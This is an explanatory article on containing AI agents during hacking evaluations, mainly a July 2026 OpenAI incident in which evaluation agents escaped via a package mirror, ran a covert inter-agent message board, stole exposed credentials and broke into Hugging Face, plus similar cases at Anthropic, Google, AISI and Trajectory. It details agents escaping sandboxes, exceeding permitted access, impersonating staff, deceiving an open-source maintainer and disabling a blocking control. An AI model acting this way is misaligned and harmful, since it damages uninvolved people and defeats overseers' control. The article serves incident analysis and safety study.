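# Containing autonomous AI agents during model evaluation on shared hosting platforms

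## Why are AI agents tested on shared infrastructure?

Containing an AI agent during evaluation means keeping it inside a bounded computing environment while its developer, or an outside tester, measures what it can do. The practice drew wide attention in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for much of the field. Developers routinely run such tests before releasing a model, usually on machines, software stores and networks that other people or other tests use at the same time.

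### The basic terms

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that gives the model its tools, instructions and memory and carries out the commands it writes. Claude Code and Codex CLI, the coding assistants of Anthropic and OpenAI, are harnesses. An evaluation agent is a model in a harness, run on a task to measure what it can or would do. In one example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent must fix a login system that accepts an empty password. Such tests score the harness and the model together, so the same model can score higher or lower with different tools. Separate software, called the test runner, starts, records and grades the attempts.

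The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems. A common type is the container, a walled-off set of files and processes on a machine that may hold many other containers. If an agent deletes every file it can see, it should destroy only the contents of its own container. Egress is outbound network traffic from a sandbox, such as a request to download a web page. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) divides isolation into three separate axes: the network, the tools the agent may use, and the host machine it might escape onto. A sandbox can be stricter on some axes than on others.

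Most programs depend on packages, ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from public repositories such as PyPI, the main one for Python. A package mirror is an internal copy of such repositories, so a sandboxed agent that needs a library for reading image files can install it without contacting PyPI. A hosting platform, such as Hugging Face, is a service where many parties store or run models, datasets and code. A credential is a password, key or token that proves identity to a service. For example, a Hugging Face token can let a program upload files under the token owner's account. People sometimes paste tokens into public files by mistake, and anyone who finds one of these exposed credentials can use it.

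### ExploitGym

OpenAI's agents were working on a benchmark called ExploitGym when they broke out. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as a test of one skill, turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Academic groups designed it, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback and access to models.

Each task starts with a real flaw and an input that triggers it, often by crashing the program. The agent also gets the source code, a description of the flaw and a copy of the software to test. It has two hours to turn the flaw into an attack that makes a separate running copy, the target, execute commands the agent has no right to run. Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs from 161 projects, 185 involve V8 (the JavaScript engine in Chrome), and 193 involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The public release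 includes 869 of them, according to the newsletter writer kenhuangus. The software's makers had patched every flaw before it was added to the benchmark.

The test runner hides a secret value, the flag, where only a successful attack can reach it. An agent must submit the right flag to pass, but that alone is not enough. In the published design, a second AI agent, the judge, reads the full record of the attempt and decides whether the first agent used the flaw it was given or some easier route. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted as successes after this check. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, of which 157 counted. The judges seem fairly reliable. On 58 attempts that human experts had labelled, one judge agreed with the experts every time and the other 56 times.

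OpenAI appears to have scored its own runs more loosely. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI to study the July incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that, as the investigators understand it, OpenAI had not implemented the second check, so a flag obtained by any route would have passed.

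Wang and colleagues do not have a known solution for every task in the benchmark, and they warn that some of the flaws may not be exploitable, which would make those tasks impossible.

### Why the safeguards come off

The public versions of these models come with classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous requests. Wang and colleagues switched them off for their main experiments under programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for approved security researchers. GPT-5.5 scored 120 without the filters but zero when they tested it with OpenAI's default filters on. In 88.2% of cases the filters stopped the agent before its first action. In the rest it got through about four requests on average and never went beyond looking around.

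The zero reflects the effect of the filter. A developer needs to know about the 120 to decide how strong the filter has to be, or to estimate the damage if someone got around it. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI says it runs such evaluations without the production classifiers for this reason. It estimates the most a model can do and designs its safeguards from the result.

Even with the filters switched off, models still refuse some requests because they learned to in training. GPT-5.4 declined 36 of the ExploitGym tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, declined 23.

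In July, OpenAI's agents ran without the classifiers, the standing instructions that OpenAI's products carry, and the review system that can check an agent's riskier actions before they happen. The need to measure hacking ability is a weaker reason for removing the instructions and the review system than for removing the classifiers. A hacking test is pointless if a classifier blocks all hacking, but it would still work if the agents were told to attack only the assigned target.

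### What agents need from outside

A sandbox with no outside connections would be the simplest to defend, but agents in it would fail many tasks just because they couldn't download the software they needed. For example, an agent compiling an old version of a program may need an old compiler. Wang and colleagues let their agents install packages from the Ubuntu and Python repositories and fetch the tools for building V8, and blocked every other outside address.

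BrowseComp, one of the benchmarks Anthropic describes, requires an agent to find obscure facts on the open web. OSWorld gives the agent control of a whole operating system, and Terminal-Bench includes jobs such as training a machine-learning model, which requires both data and software. Before the incident, OpenAI configured its sandboxes by workload. Some were meant to have no internet access or tools. Others could install packages from internal mirrors or reach web content through a web cache, an intermediary meant to apply central rules about what the agent could fetch.

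### Who shares what, and who can get hurt

At a single developer, thousands of runs may depend on the same supporting services. OpenAI's package mirror was an installation of JFrog's Artifactory, and many runs logged in to it with the same credential. METR notes that Artifactory does not isolate users' activity, so an agent could see which packages other agents were installing. Sharing these services puts the developer and other runs at risk, and those runs' results may become worthless. Heavy agent activity knocked OpenAI's mirror offline on July 4. In a separate episode, an agent replaced a stored piece of test software with its own version, which other runs could have picked up, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data.

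Testers also rent computing power, or an outside tester runs the evaluation on its own machines. Inspect, the evaluation software that UK AISI publishes, can put an agent's tools in a container on the tester's own machine. An add-on, *Collection of sandboxes for Inspect AI*, moves the sandboxes to the cloud companies Modal or Daytona, so that a tester can run more attempts at once than one machine could hold. Several organisations then share responsibility. Wang and colleagues, for example, ran much of their study on Google Cloud and reached the models over the internet through the developers' official interfaces. An escape could harm the cloud company or its other customers. In July, an OpenAI agent took over a container that a Modal customer had rented to run an application for CyberGym, a related security benchmark. The application was open to the public without a login, and Modal says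 that its own platform and the isolation between its customers were not breached.

Agents put the most people at risk on public hosting platforms, where most users have no connection to the test. Developers publish benchmarks and evaluation data on Hugging Face, which gives an agent a reason to look there, but the platform also stores other users' private models and datasets. The July intrusion reached Hugging Face's production systems, some of its internal code and some private datasets. It also affected individual users of Hugging Face and of a storage service, whose exposed credentials the agents had found online. None of these people had agreed to take part in an evaluation or had any say in how OpenAI built its sandbox.

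### One run from launch to score

An ordinary ExploitGym run begins when the test runner picks a task and starts two containers, one for the agent and one for the target. They share a physical machine with other runs. Wang and colleagues gave each agent four processor cores, and their smaller Google Cloud machines had 96 virtual cores, so by core count each machine could run about two dozen agents at once. Containers start from stored templates called images. At OpenAI, the store that supplied packages also held images for target containers. A run therefore uses a shared machine, and possibly a shared store, before the agent does anything.

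The harness now sends the task to the model. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, the model runs outside the sandbox on its developer's servers, which are also shared. The harness carries text back and forth between the model and the sandbox, about 375 times per task for GPT-5.5.

The agent reads the code, tries the crashing input and finds that it lacks a tool, so it requests a package. At OpenAI, this request went to the mirror. This contact deserves the most attention of any in the run because the mirror had to accept requests from inside the sandbox and fetch software from outside. It therefore offered an indirect path, a route to the outside through a permitted service. Wang and colleagues instead placed the boundary at an egress proxy, a gateway that passes requests only to addresses on a fixed list. Their agents downloaded software from the public repositories themselves, which many other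 people use.

The agent then attacks the target, which runs in its own container and responds over an internal network. After a failed attempt, the agent can have the target reset to a clean state. If the attack works, the agent reads the flag and submits it. In the academic runs, two judges built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed the record of each captured flag, and people settled the cases where the judges' verdicts differed.

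Nothing in this sequence requires the agent to visit Hugging Face.

### Isolation against realistic measurement

A more closed environment is safer, but it may measure less of what the model can do. A test like BrowseComp, which measures web browsing, can't work without web access. OpenAI says its controls before July balanced security and utility based on how it understood the threat at the time.

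Isolation seems to be much less of a drawback for ExploitGym. Its agents achieved the 157 and 120 successes when they could download little besides packages and build tools. Wang and colleagues restricted the network for security and also because an agent with a search engine might look up an answer instead of working one out. Tight restrictions can therefore make a score more accurate as well as safer to obtain. The study did not test the agents with open access, so it is unknown how many more tasks they would have solved.

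Limits on time and tools can lower an agent's score, as limits on network access do. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit from two hours to six, Claude Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks without a clear plateau, so the two-hour score understates its ability. They add that specialised tools or repeated attempts might raise scores further. Testers who want to measure an agent's full ability therefore have good reason to give it more time and tools, but both also give it more chances to escape the test environment. OpenAI did something similar in its own ExploitGym runs, giving some agents far larger reasoning budgets than any of its public products offer.

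## What happened at Hugging Face in July 2026?

The ExploitGym runs with those very large reasoning budgets led to a break-in at Hugging Face from July 11 to July 13, 2026. Two OpenAI models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public with its normal safeguards on. The other, an unreleased internal research model of about the same size, did most of the damage. OpenAI says it had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. METR calls it HPIM, short for "highly-persistent internal model".

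Hugging Face, OpenAI, and the METR and Redwood researchers have all published first-hand accounts. Hugging Face used logs of the attack and OpenAI used data from its own systems, while METR and Redwood analysed the agents' messages to each other and about 1,300 run transcripts. The accounts agree on the main events of July 8 to 13. METR did not examine the training runs of May or the later break-in at OpenAI itself, so those parts rely on OpenAI's account. OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, a security company it hired, validated its key findings.

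### Notes in the package mirror

The trouble began in OpenAI's package mirror. The first file that OpenAI knows an agent wrote there dates from April 20.

On May 8, during training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive. Its sandbox had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent worked on the problem for a long time and then tried to make the mirror fetch the documents. The attempt failed but left a file in the mirror.

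On May 12 another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach, so it left a note in the mirror asking any agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, an agent in the same experiment needed the same file. It could read the web through OpenAI's web cache, and it searched Hugging Face using a token that a user had exposed publicly. Other agents were by now finding notes in the mirror and adding their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The agents could write these notes without breaking into anything, because the shared credential that OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them write files.

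By May 26, agents had used tips from the board to help find a flaw in the mirror that let them send requests through it to outside websites. On the same day, agents in an unrelated project found six exposed Hugging Face tokens while using the web cache. They used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and to set up a relay for web traffic in a Space, a small web application that a user hosts on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this episode to the July break-in, but its agents were writing to other people's Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before anyone outside the company knew of a problem.

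On June 26, during an ExploitGym evaluation, agents exploited a flaw in how the mirror issued credentials and gave their shared login administrator rights. They created their own administrator accounts and, over the following week, ran commands on the mirror and shared the results on the board.

Their traffic caused the outage of July 4. Responders investigating it on July 5 found an unauthorised account and other changes, and they took the mirror offline. A rebuilt version was running early on July 6. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flawed route, limited the kinds of request agents could make and reported the flaw to JFrog, the mirror's maker. The rebuild also wiped the message board, although the response leaders did not know the board's significance. Evaluations resumed on July 7.

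### Online again, July 8 to 10

The repairs worked for less than two days. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new mirror failed on July 6. At 00:06 UTC on July 8 an agent got through and opened the public bug tracker of Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser.

At 16:01 UTC agents began leaving notes in the mirror again, using a method that did not depend on the credential OpenAI had removed. OpenAI points out that the internal research model had trained during the weeks when the earlier board and internet route existed. The board the agents used most appeared that evening. METR traces it to an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 and asked for help with an impossible task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages.

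On July 9, two agents separately broke out of their sandboxes and took full control of the virtual machines underneath. One of them then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked that attempt, as designed, but the agent got out through the mirror, which was still open.

That day the agents also gained two bases outside OpenAI. One was the CyberGym application that a Modal customer had left open to the public. An agent came across it while looking for ExploitGym solutions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter companion to the technical report. It found no solutions there, but by the evening agents had full control of the customer's container and could use it to run commands and relay traffic. The other base was a user's account at a file-storage service that OpenAI identifies only as "Organization 1". An agent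 had found the login in a public archive of pasted text.

On the morning of July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. All of them let the holder upload and change files. The agent posted them on the message board, where agents in other runs could get them. The agents spent the rest of the day asking for access to private datasets and trying to open accounts. OpenAI has told METR that it has not seen any attempt to open an account succeed.

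### Inside Hugging Face, July 11 to 13

Hugging Face runs machines called workers that process the datasets its users upload. Early on July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in this processing. At 04:38 UTC, a production worker returned its internal configuration, which included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. Within half an hour, those credentials were on the message board. METR found that after a second agent reproduced the attack and posted it, hundreds of agents dropped their other projects and turned to Hugging Face.

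Until 16:07 UTC, the agents could read some of what was on a worker but could not run commands on it. Then an agent used another flaw in the dataset processing to run a command on a worker. An agent soon built a tool for controlling many workers at once, which sent instructions and collected results through a public dataset on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 workers.

Workers hold credentials for communicating with the rest of the company's systems, and the agents used these to move further in. Before midnight they had full control of at least one production machine. Around midnight they gained read-only, administrator-level access to the inventory of a cluster, a group of machines managed as one. Early on July 12 they created containers in two more clusters, at least one of them with access to the host machine. OpenAI says the agents went from running code on a single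 worker to this level of control across several clusters in under 13 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part in this. One of its agents repeated the attack on a different worker and obtained temporary credentials, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to use them to reach more secrets. Other Sol agents copied or read a few rows of private data.

A large share of the runs stopped at about the same time early on July 12, including those of every agent that METR identified as a central coordinator of the attack. METR doesn't know why. The number of messages fell, but the remaining agents did some of the most serious damage. That afternoon they collected passwords for production databases, keys to cloud services and private code, and dozens of keys to other companies' services. Late that evening they used a stolen key to connect the Modal customer's container to Hugging Face's private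 network. From there they could reach source code that the network had protected, and by 00:50 UTC on July 13 they were downloading it.

The agents also changed the code in one private repository and submitted the change as a draft. The draft set off Hugging Face's automated testing system, which ran a command the agents had written. Nobody merged the draft, and it never became part of a release.

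Hugging Face's security team cut off the agents' network access on July 13. The last action the company recovered was at 14:14 UTC that day, about two and a half days after the agents obtained the first worker's credentials.

### OpenAI's own systems, July 13 to 25

The agents remained active inside OpenAI after losing access to Hugging Face. On the morning of July 13, they had used another unknown flaw to run code on the rebuilt mirror and steal the key it used to sign credentials. With that key, they could make themselves administrators at any time.

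Some of the stolen key material, and code for using it, remained in a part of the mirror that anyone on the system could read. On July 19, agents built on a different unreleased model found them and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI says this model belongs to the same family as Astra, the flagship model it was preparing to release, but had different later-stage training. Anything the earlier runs had saved in shared storage was available to later agents running any model, even if the earlier runs were no longer active.

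The agents then gained administrator control of a research cluster that supported OpenAI's virtual machines. They also read 956 entries in the company's store of passwords and keys, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. They set up public gateways that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. In another run that day, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to break out of a container and take over the machine running it.

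An alert at 12:03 UTC led OpenAI to investigate. At 17:34 an agent captured the flag for its assigned task, which OpenAI records as a solution to the intended challenge. Three minutes later responders began shutting down the runs. Early the next day they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had been using for messages.

OpenAI connected its own case to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20 because the same stolen credentials had come up in both investigations. It told the public on July 21, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the internal research model. JFrog has since fixed flaws in the mirror software. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) links to release notes in which JFrog credits OpenAI with finding eight of them.

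### How large was the attack?

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. By METR's count, about 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, sending one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Only a small minority of the agents launched ever joined the board, but most of those that did went on to join the attack. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, and over 90% of them took part, some perhaps only briefly. METR relied heavily on AI models to sort the messages and transcripts, and it warns that these models were often unreliable. Its data is also missing a small part of the activity. The total number of messages is more reliable than the figures that depended on a model's judgement of what an agent was doing.

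Hugging Face's technical timeline of July 27, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions, such as commands and requests, in some 6,280 clusters of related activity. The security writer Schneier (2026) quotes these totals in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13, about four and a half days, at an average of roughly 2.7 a minute.

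They were not evenly spread. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the count for each day:

| Day | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 |
| July 10 | 1,135 |
| July 11 | 7,677 |
| July 12 | 3,892 |
| July 13 | 1,130 |

The total of 17,600 actions includes some that took place outside Hugging Face. More than a quarter came on July 9 and 10, before any agent had got into Hugging Face's production systems. The total may also be too low for the whole campaign, because Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered from logs that the agents had left on an outside machine.

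Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face's account, reported that most of the actions failed. OpenAI's figures of 41 workers and four private code repositories are a better measure of how far the attack got than the number of actions. That number still mattered, because the agents could fail thousands of times while they looked for the few steps that worked.

### What the agents took and changed

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* that an intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not yet know whose agents were responsible or whether customers' data was affected. The journalist Shivam reported in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* that by July 27 the company had concluded that the only customer content the agents accessed was a set of ExploitGym solutions stored in five datasets.

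OpenAI describes the copied data somewhat differently. It lists a 16-megabyte private archive from CyberGym, a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from a user's account, and rows from private datasets, including ten from a dataset for evaluating models. Some of this may be the same material under another name, since the two benchmarks are related. In both accounts, the customer data taken was mainly test material, not a broad collection of users' private models.

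The agents copied four Hugging Face code repositories and reached an internal storage area. They also obtained credentials for the company's databases, cloud services, private network and messaging platform. OpenAI says the agents checked that the messaging credentials worked, but does not report that they read any conversations. Hugging Face closed the two routes into its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It advised all its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

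Some of the stolen material was publicly visible because the agents used public repositories on Hugging Face to store and move it. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by a security company, reports that the company's automated monitoring catalogued 544 files from two of these repositories over eight and a half hours on July 11 and 12, and downloaded 510 of them. They included the agents' tools and stolen files with their contents largely intact. The company therefore obtained some of the stolen data without breaking into anything, and other people could have done the same while the repositories were open. The agents had encrypted some of what they stored in public, including the smaller CyberGym archive, which limits what a stranger could have learned from it.

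Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces. It also checked the software packages and container images it publishes and found them clean. These findings matter to far more people than the theft does, because developers download files from Hugging Face and run them on their own machines, so a tampered file could have spread the attack to them.

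Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that even if no unauthorised package was released, this does not prove the agents lacked the access to alter one. OpenAI's account partly supports him, because agents did change a private code repository and start an automated job from it.

Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote Hugging Face's timeline, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and that every destructive command it sent to the company's cloud provider was set to run only as a simulation. His claim covers only those commands, and the agents did make real changes when they created containers and edited code.

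### Accounts at other services

On July 28, OpenAI (2026) updated its first public statement to say that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services during the Hugging Face incident. The agents used one account to relay traffic and stage material, used another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI also mentioned a few more accounts that agents had entered during other evaluations.

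At Organization 1, the agents stored credentials, payloads and responses from Hugging Face's systems between July 9 and July 13. OpenAI found no sign that they had harmed the service or reached anything beyond that one user's account. The Modal customer was worse off because agents used its container to launch the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents also sent traffic through public tools, such as sites for sharing text and taking screenshots of web pages, so some of the attack's traffic came from services with no connection to either company. OpenAI found no break-in at any of these services.

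### Key dates

All times are in UTC, and all dates are in 2026.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | An agent writes the earliest known file to OpenAI's package mirror | OpenAI |
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note in the mirror asking other agents for a file | OpenAI |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the mirror; agents in an unrelated project write to Hugging Face with exposed credentials | OpenAI |
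| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the mirror | OpenAI |
| July 4–6 | The mirror fails; responders take it offline and rebuild it | OpenAI |
| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resume | OpenAI |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again (00:06) and start a new message board (16:01) | OpenAI |
| July 9 | Agents take over a Modal customer's container and begin using an account at Organization 1 | OpenAI |
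| July 10 | An agent finds and shares 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials (09:41) | OpenAI |
| July 11 | A Hugging Face worker reveals production credentials (04:38); an agent runs its first command on a worker (16:07) | OpenAI |
| July 12 | Agents extend their control to several clusters and copy private benchmark files | OpenAI |
| July 13 | Agents copy private source code (00:50) and steal the mirror's signing key (08:46) | OpenAI |
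| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the agents; last recovered action (14:14) | noze |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | Hugging Face |
| July 19 | Agents take control of an OpenAI research cluster; an alert (12:03) leads OpenAI to start stopping the runs (17:37) | OpenAI |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | OpenAI |
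| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the internal research model | OpenAI |
| July 27 | Hugging Face publishes its technical timeline | Hugging Face |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | OpenAI |

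## Which other evaluations reached real systems in 2026?

Anthropic began searching its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, and found three break-ins by its own models. Google, Meta, UK AISI and the AI safety company Trajectory Labs later reported cases too. In most of these cases, the agents didn't need to escape their sandboxes because the sandboxes already had internet access.

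### Anthropic's three break-ins

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have got online. Six of those runs led to break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. All six involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, an Israeli company that builds and runs hacking tests for AI developers.

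As in ExploitGym, each run was a capture-the-flag exercise. The agent had to get the flag by breaking into a machine on a fictional network. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The prompt also didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect Anthropic's public products, though they kept their safety training.

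Four of the six runs used Claude Opus 4.7 and reached the same organisation. Irregular had given the fictional target a name that matched a real company's web address. When the agents had trouble reaching the simulated company, they found the real one online and attacked it. They took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live business data, which Anthropic considers the most serious damage of the three incidents. All four agents eventually wrote in their reasoning that the system was real, but none stopped because of it.

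In the second incident, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. The agent needed an email address to open an account, and at one stage it tried and failed to get money for a phone number. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if this were the real internet. It later dismissed this concern, partly because the computers showed the year 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged the environment.

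The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems took it down, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely installs packages to scan them for malware. The agent collected that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. The agent didn't know the company existed when it uploaded the package.

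The third incident involved an unreleased research model. When it could not reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application with well-known techniques. It later determined that the machine was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Nobody noticed the three incidents at the time, and the earliest went undetected for about three months. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it began the review, identified the incidents the next day, and notified Irregular and the organisations on July 27. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected the break-ins.

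Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told its models that everything they could reach was simulated. This argument is convincing for the third incident, fairly convincing for the second, and weaker for the four Opus 4.7 runs. Anthropic says that agents which recognised a real system continued because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but its detailed account describes that reasoning in only two of those four runs.

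Anthropic also notes that only the newest of its three models stopped, which would fit a trend of better behaviour in newer models. It rightly warns against reading much into this. The three models faced different scenarios, and two of them account for only one run each.

### Google, Meta and the same contractor

Irregular's environment had also let other developers' models reach the internet. In May, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a capture-the-flag exercise there. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* reports that the fictional targets shared names with real companies, as in the Opus 4.7 runs. According to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, Gemini guessed passwords in one case and, in the other two, found exposed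 credentials in a public repository.

Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the model thought the sites were part of the test and that it stopped in all three cases. By the time it stopped, it had already gained access to the sites. Google learned of the incidents from Irregular in late July, about two months after they happened.

Google attributes the incident to a bug in the test environment that gave the agents internet access, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Irregular told reporters that this was the same issue it had already reported. Much of the press called the incident a breakout, and TechCentral.ie writes that Gemini bypassed the test's safeguards. Google and Irregular both have reason to prefer the explanation of a configuration error over an escape, but their account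 matches what Anthropic found in its own transcripts, where the internet connection was open.

TechRadar suggests that Gemini's may have been the earliest of these incidents, but Anthropic's go back to April.

Meta has disclosed much less. It said in August that its incident with Irregular involved neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack. The Indian Express also lists OpenAI among the developers that have disclosed incidents linked to the contractor.

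The number of incidents depends on how they are counted. Irregular describes them as a single issue, which makes sense to an engineer because one fault explains most or all of them and one repair should prevent more. For the affected companies, Anthropic's and Google's tests alone caused six separate break-ins, though there may be fewer than six victims if any company appears on both lists. Developers hire outside testers partly to get an independent view of their models, but when several developers hire the same tester, a mistake in its set-up affects all of them.

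### The UK's AI Security Institute

UK AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The institute wanted to compare a new range with an existing one, and it switched off the developers' classifiers for the runs. They took place between July 25 and July 28, starting four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

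AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs (8%). In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the volunteers who maintain the project, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

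The same agent sent files and messages to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. One member of the public was suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. Another agent left public notes on GitHub, similar to the message board in OpenAI's package mirror. The notes invited other agents on the same challenge to cooperate and directed them to accounts and files the agent had set up. Later agents found and used them.

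Scientific American reports that AISI considers the Mythos 5 sequence its clearest example so far of an agent deceiving a real person without being told to, although the institute calls the behaviour only "potentially" deceptive. AISI isn't sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario.

The 8% is an average over very different models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in their 44 runs. That leaves nine of the ten runs with such actions to Mythos 5, or 21% of its 43 runs. Mythos 5 is newer than Opus 4.7, so this is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic's newer models behave better.

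Even the 21% figure needs careful interpretation. Most of the actions belonged to one long line of activity by one agent, and some later agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind, so the nine runs were not nine independent decisions to attack somebody. A mistake in some prompts also led agents to believe wrongly that they could not solve the challenge without going outside its scope. However, AISI adds that agents went outside it even in some runs where they had everything they needed.

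On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour, but unsanctioned activity had been going on across different runs since July 25. The institute had no real-time monitoring designed for the evaluation. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and concedes that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

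The agents did not try to break out of their virtual machines or attack AISI's own systems. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on somebody being alert.

### An impossible task at Epoch AI's expense

In October, Trajectory Labs tested whether agents would do things they had no permission to do when deliberately given an impossible task. It asked them to find the official answers to problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but the problems did not exist. It also instructed them repeatedly never to stop or give up.

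Epoch AI, the research organisation that develops FrontierMath, had not agreed to this. Trajectory had allowed the agents to look for answers on Epoch's public website, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*. Trajectory says the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest large model. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* notes that Epoch has not independently confirmed this, and that the protections in the model's public interface were switched on. In that respect, the test was closer to ordinary use than Anthropic's or AISI's, which ran with reduced safeguards and set hacking as the task.

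On October 20 about 40 agents started probing Epoch's live website for administrators' credentials and the benchmark's evaluation logs. (Punto Informatico gives 80 agents, perhaps counting later runs.) Epoch's staff noticed while it was happening. They planted a fake endpoint, an address where programs can request data, and opened a hotline where the agents could write to them. Within three hours the agents had sent 36,411 requests to the endpoint and 487 messages to the hotline. In some messages the agents posed as Epoch employees, and in others as engineers or auditors who needed the benchmark's data.

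The agents sent roughly 900 requests each, which measures their persistence but not damage, because the endpoint was a decoy. Epoch later found more than 200 attempts to open the real evaluation logs, which better indicate what the agents were trying to get. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents accessed no private data in any of the October events.

Trajectory discovered the activity separately when it read the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the website.

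On October 23, some of the agents recognised the copy and reached the real site despite a redirect meant to keep them away from it. Trajectory blocked the address they had used, but an agent found another. Trajectory then set its network proxy to refuse direct connections to Epoch, but an agent fetched public pages from the site through an outside service that reads web pages for its users.

The agents had also made a message board in a shared cache of software packages, much like the mirror OpenAI's agents had used. In one case, an agent posted a technique that worked on a deliberately vulnerable copy of Epoch's site, and a second agent used the technique to get credentials and finish its task. If Trajectory has identified its model correctly, two developers' models have now used this kind of service to pass messages between agents.

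From October 26, Epoch knowingly took part in further runs with internet access. The agents sent more than 65,000 requests to the planted endpoint and again posed as staff. Trajectory then moved to environments with no network and gave the agents a control that appeared to be blocking their connection. The agents disabled it in all three runs that finished. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* explains that the control was a mock-up, so the agents had shown a willingness to switch off a barrier but had not got through a real one. TecnoAndroid therefore goes too far in presenting the result as proof that even complete isolation did not stop them.

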